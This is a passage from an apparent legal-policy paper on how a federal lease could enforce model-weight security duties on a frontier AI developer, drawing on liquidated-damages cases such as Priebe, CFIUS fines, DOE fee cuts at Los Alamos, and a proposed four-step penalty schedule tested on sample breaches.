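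The company complained that the rate was a standard one, not calculated for field packs, and that it was meant to speed up delivery. The court upheld the deduction, asking only whether the amount was reasonable, however officials had arrived at it. The government could also hope that the sum would encourage prompt delivery, as long as it was a fair forecast of the harm.

Courts will not enforce an agreed sum if the breach could not have caused any harm. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), a company sold dried eggs to the government for shipment to wartime allies. It had the eggs inspected by May 22 instead of May 18, but the government did not ask for any until May 26, and the company then delivered on time. The government still deducted 10 cents a pound for the late inspection. The Supreme Court called this deduction a penalty, although four justices dissented. The Court also said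 that officials could not impose penalties through a purchasing contract unless Congress had plainly allowed it.

*Priebe* could make penalties for late reports hard to enforce. If a developer sends a routine security report four days late and nothing has gone wrong, it can argue that the delay harmed nobody. The Court suggested that it might have decided differently if the contract had required the company to notify the government when the certificates were ready, because the government might then have used the dates to plan shipping. A lease could therefore state how the agency uses each report. For example, the Army might use theft reports to warn other bases and search for the stolen copy, and a late report would delay both.

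A fair sum for AI harms is difficult to choose. A stolen model might be out of date within months, or criminals might use it to attack hospitals. A forecast might come to a few million dollars if it covered only the Army's own costs, or to billions if it covered every possible victim, and no developer would sign a contract with the larger sum.

The difficulty also helps the government, because a forecast is harder to prove unreasonable when the harm is hard to measure. In the field-pack case, the Federal Circuit accepted that late packs could harm the troops' readiness for combat, which has no market price. It also quoted an earlier ruling that harm to "the public convenience" is hard to measure. That reasoning supports counting harms beyond the Army's own costs. But the government was buying goods in those cases, and no court appears to have decided whether the government, as a landlord,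 can count the danger to the public from a stolen AI model.

Congress could settle the question by authorizing such sums, as the rules on foreign investment already do. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalties and damages* (2022) lets a national-security agreement set liquidated damages based on a reasonable assessment of "the harm to the national security" from a breach. The agreement must also let the government seek less for a minor breach.

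### Fines and monitors for foreign investors

Those agreements come from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury. It reviews foreign purchases of American companies and can approve a purchase on condition that the companies sign a national-security agreement. According to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the agreements can restrict access to certain technology and require companies to keep separate computer networks and accept outside monitors and auditors. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions.

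CFIUS lists nine fines since 2018, totaling about $91 million. T-Mobile's fine makes up two-thirds of that. The company signed its agreement in 2018, while merging with Sprint. Between August 2020 and June 2021, it failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly. A weight-security clause would cover similar failures.

The table shows the largest fines for breaking an agreement.

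| Year | Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | T-Mobile's unauthorized access and late reports | $60 million |
| 2024 | Failure to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary | $18 million, and the foreign buyer had to sell its interest |
| 2024 | Removal of all the independent directors, which left nobody overseeing security | $8.5 million |
| 2018 | Repeated breaches, including missing security policies and inadequate reports | $1 million |

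In the $8.5 million case, the company's majority shareholders removed every independent director, which left the security director post vacant and stopped the board's security committee from functioning. CFIUS treated this loss of oversight as the breach and did not have to prove that anyone had stolen anything. An AI lease could likewise treat a developer's dismissal of its monitor as a breach.

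The committee can also send a letter that records a violation without fining the company. It has done this for first offenses and for accidental breaches that did little harm, and it can count the letter against the company after another violation. This resembles the lower part of the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

The system is slow. T-Mobile received a notice of penalty in 2023 for violations that had ended in June 2021, and the case ended in 2024. An AI developer might have replaced a stolen model several times by then. After the committee proposes a fine, a rule in the Federal Register (2024) gives the company 20 business days to object and the committee another 20 to decide.

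Enforcement seems to have weakened since 2024. Officials made 40 site visits in 2025, about half as many as in 2024. The annual report discloses no fines, though Pillsbury, a law firm, cautions that there may still have been some. In February 2025 the administration adopted a policy of replacing open-ended agreements with actions that companies can complete by a set date, according to A&O Shearman. Companies cannot complete a duty to guard model weights by a set date, because the duty lasts as long as the weights are worth stealing.

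Treasury is still willing to fine companies under a newer program covering American investment in Chinese technology. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) describes a company fined for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,478 investment in a Chinese AI firm in April 2025. The fine was more than twice the investment. Treasury imposed it in July 2026 and announced it in October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

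The foreign-investment fines suggest that officials will use moderate penalties, but they are weaker evidence that a lease could include them, because Congress gave the committee the power to impose fines, while an agency that leases land would be relying on its contract. The 2024 rule raised the maximum fine for breaking an agreement, but only for agreements signed after it took effect. An agency that set penalties too low in a 2027 lease could similarly be stuck with them for 50 years, unless the lease adjusted them for inflation.

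### Fee cuts at Los Alamos

The Energy Department (DOE) pays private contractors to run its nuclear weapons laboratories, and it can reduce their fees after a safety or security failure. Congress requires a fee-reduction clause in these contracts, according to DOE's *Acquisition regulations*. The current clause, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), divides failures into three degrees. The degrees for classified information are as follows.

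| Degree | Example | Cut in the fee for that period |
|---|---|---|
| First | Putting Top Secret information at risk | 26% to 100% |
| Second | Putting Secret information at risk | 11% to 26% |
| Third | Putting Confidential information at risk, or failing to fix a known weakness | Up to 11% |

The department's contracting officer sets the cut without needing the contractor's agreement. The officer must consider whether the contractor could have controlled the event, what precautions it took, and whether it found the problem itself. A contractor that loses Top Secret information and does not report it promptly commits a second first-degree failure, which gives it good reason to report. Model weights have no official levels like Secret and Top Secret, so a lease that used degrees of failure would have to define each degree, perhaps by what a model could do in tests.

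The department made one of its largest cuts to a contractor's pay in 2014. That February, a drum of plutonium waste that Los Alamos had packed incorrectly burst at an underground disposal site in New Mexico and exposed 21 workers to low doses of radiation. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015) reported that the department found a first-degree failure and paid the contractor $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million. According to Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015), the department also took a year off the contract, a penalty similar to refusing a builder its next phase of land.

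The decision came about ten months after the accident, much faster than the T-Mobile fine. The contractor's loss was only about 6% of the accident's cost, which the Los Angeles Times estimated at nearly $1 billion. One nuclear scientist still thought the cut was excessive and said that it "doesn't fix anything".

An earlier case shows that an agency can penalize weak security without proving a theft. In 2004 Los Alamos reported that it could not find two classified computer disks. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed, but the search exposed serious weaknesses in how the laboratory tracked classified material. Officials also found safety problems around the same time. The University of California, which ran the laboratory, received $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million, according to NNSA (2005).

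The department has also been lenient. The Los Alamos contractor scored 68% for 2012, below the 80% it needed to extend its contract, but an official waived the requirement. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *More WIPP Fallout* (2014) says the group learned of the waiver by suing for the evaluation, and that Congress then made the department report any further waivers. The government fined the contractor at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, $577,500 over a leak of classified information. Truthout's *Nuclear Weapons Labs Hit With Sizable Fines for New Security Violations* says the contractor had earned more than $26 million in fees and bonuses the year before.

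Fee cuts are easy to enforce because the government already has the money. In a lease, the developer pays the government, but the Army could achieve a similar effect by setting the rent above the market rate and refunding the difference each year that the developer met its safety obligations. It could not refund more than that, because the leasing statute requires at least the market rent. Market rent for bare land is also small compared with the value of the computing, so a letter of credit could secure a much larger sum.

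### The weight-security clause in four steps

Under the sample clause in the first section, the Army could only do nothing, claim damages it could hardly prove, or terminate the lease. The following version gives the Army four steps. This version assumes that the frontier developer signs directly with the Army, provides a $75 million letter of credit, and has its parent company guarantee anything above that amount.

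> (a) The Developer shall protect all model weights trained or stored on the Premises as the 2027 Security Standard requires, and shall report any unauthorized access to the Agency within 72 hours of discovering it.
>
> (b) The Developer shall pay for a Monitor chosen by the Agency, and shall give the Monitor the records and access needed to check compliance.
>
> (c) If the Developer breaches (a) or (b), the Agency may take any step in the Schedule for which it has the evidence.
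>
> (d) Within 5 business days of a notice, the Developer may ask the Expert to decide what the Standard means. The Expert shall decide within 15 business days.

| Step | Evidence | Time to cure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | The monitor or an inspector finds a missing precaution or a late report | 30 days, or 3 days if outsiders can reach the weights | No payment if the developer cures the breach in time |
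| 2. Daily sum | The monitor confirms that the breach continues | The payments stop when the developer cures it | $250,000 a day, for up to 90 days |
| 3. Suspension of training | Records show that the developer concealed a breach, or step 2 has run for 90 days | Training resumes when the monitor confirms the cure | $50 million for concealment, and no extra sum for delay |
| 4. Theft or defiance | An independent panel finds that a breach led to a theft, or that the developer ignored a suspension | None for the developer; its lender has 60 days to propose a new tenant | Removal from the site, and $250 million for a theft. A developer that reported the theft in time stays and pays $100 million |

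The sums come from invented estimates, but an agency could defend its own figures with the same kind of calculation. Suppose a theft would cost the government and the public $250 million on average, including the cost of investigating it and protecting likely targets. If an unprotected server has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a theft each day, the expected harm is $250,000 a day. If one concealed breach in five has already led to a theft, the expected harm from concealing a breach is $50 million. The clause should subtract earlier payments for the same breach from the sum for a theft. Otherwise the developer would pay twice for one harm, and a court might call the total a penalty.

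Under this clause, the developer that faced a $300 million bill for encryption would gain little by waiting. After 90 days it would have paid $22.5 million, and the Army could then suspend the training run it had been trying to protect.

The clause is a weaker deterrent when a breach is worth billions. If a developer could earn an extra $2 billion by hiding a problem until its new model was on sale, even the certainty of paying $250 million would not stop it. A larger sum would be harder to defend as a forecast of the harm, so the Army would have to rely on suspension and removal. The threat of removal is more believable than the threat of termination because removal would leave the builder's lease in place.

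### Testing the clause on three breaches

Suppose first that a software update switches off the access log on one server. The developer notices three days later, tells the monitor and restores the log the same day. The Army sends a notice under step 1, and the developer pays nothing. This is sensible for one lapse, but a developer could let the log fail every month and fix it every time. The clause needs another sentence to prevent that, such as one that removes the cure period after a third notice for the same problem within a year.

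A concealed breach is a harder case. Suppose the developer discovers in March that a contractor has copied the weights to an unapproved server. The developer deletes the copy and tells nobody. In September the monitor finds the transfer in an old backup of the network records, along with messages in which managers discussed it. The Army can go straight to step 3, suspend training and claim $50 million from the letter of credit, even if nobody outside the company opened the copied weights.

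The developer would cite *Priebe* and argue that a copy it had already deleted could not harm anyone. The Army could answer that it lost six months in which to check whether the contractor had made a second copy. That answer would be stronger if the agreement stated that the Army uses reports for this purpose.

The penalties should also make reporting a problem less expensive than hiding it. If the developer had reported the copy in March and secured the weights within three days, it would have paid nothing. For an actual theft, it would pay $100 million if it reported promptly. If it hid the theft, it would pay $250 million if the monitor found out, or $125 million on average at a 50% chance of detection. At a 20% chance, the average would fall to $50 million, less than the penalty for reporting. The threat of removal might still deter the developer from hiding a theft, but the clause depends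 heavily on a competent monitor.

The last test is an honest disagreement over what the standard means. Suppose the standard requires encryption whenever the weights are "not in use". The developer pauses training over a weekend and leaves an unencrypted copy in the chips' memory so that it can restart quickly on Monday. The developer says the weights are still in use, and the Army disagrees. A broader definition would not help. The revoked 2025 order defined "lab-security measures" as steps against threats such as unauthorized access to a data center's information, according to AGORA, and both sides could claim to have taken such steps.

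Under paragraph (d), the expert would decide within 20 business days of the notice, half the time CFIUS and a company can take to resolve a proposed fine. The daily sum should not build up during that time if the developer had a reasonable argument, but the developer should still have to encrypt the weights during pauses until the expert decides. Otherwise, it could start a dispute whenever it wanted another month without encrypting them. The two sides should also name the expert before any dispute and require both signatures for a replacement, so that neither a new administration nor the developer can choose a friendlier one alone.
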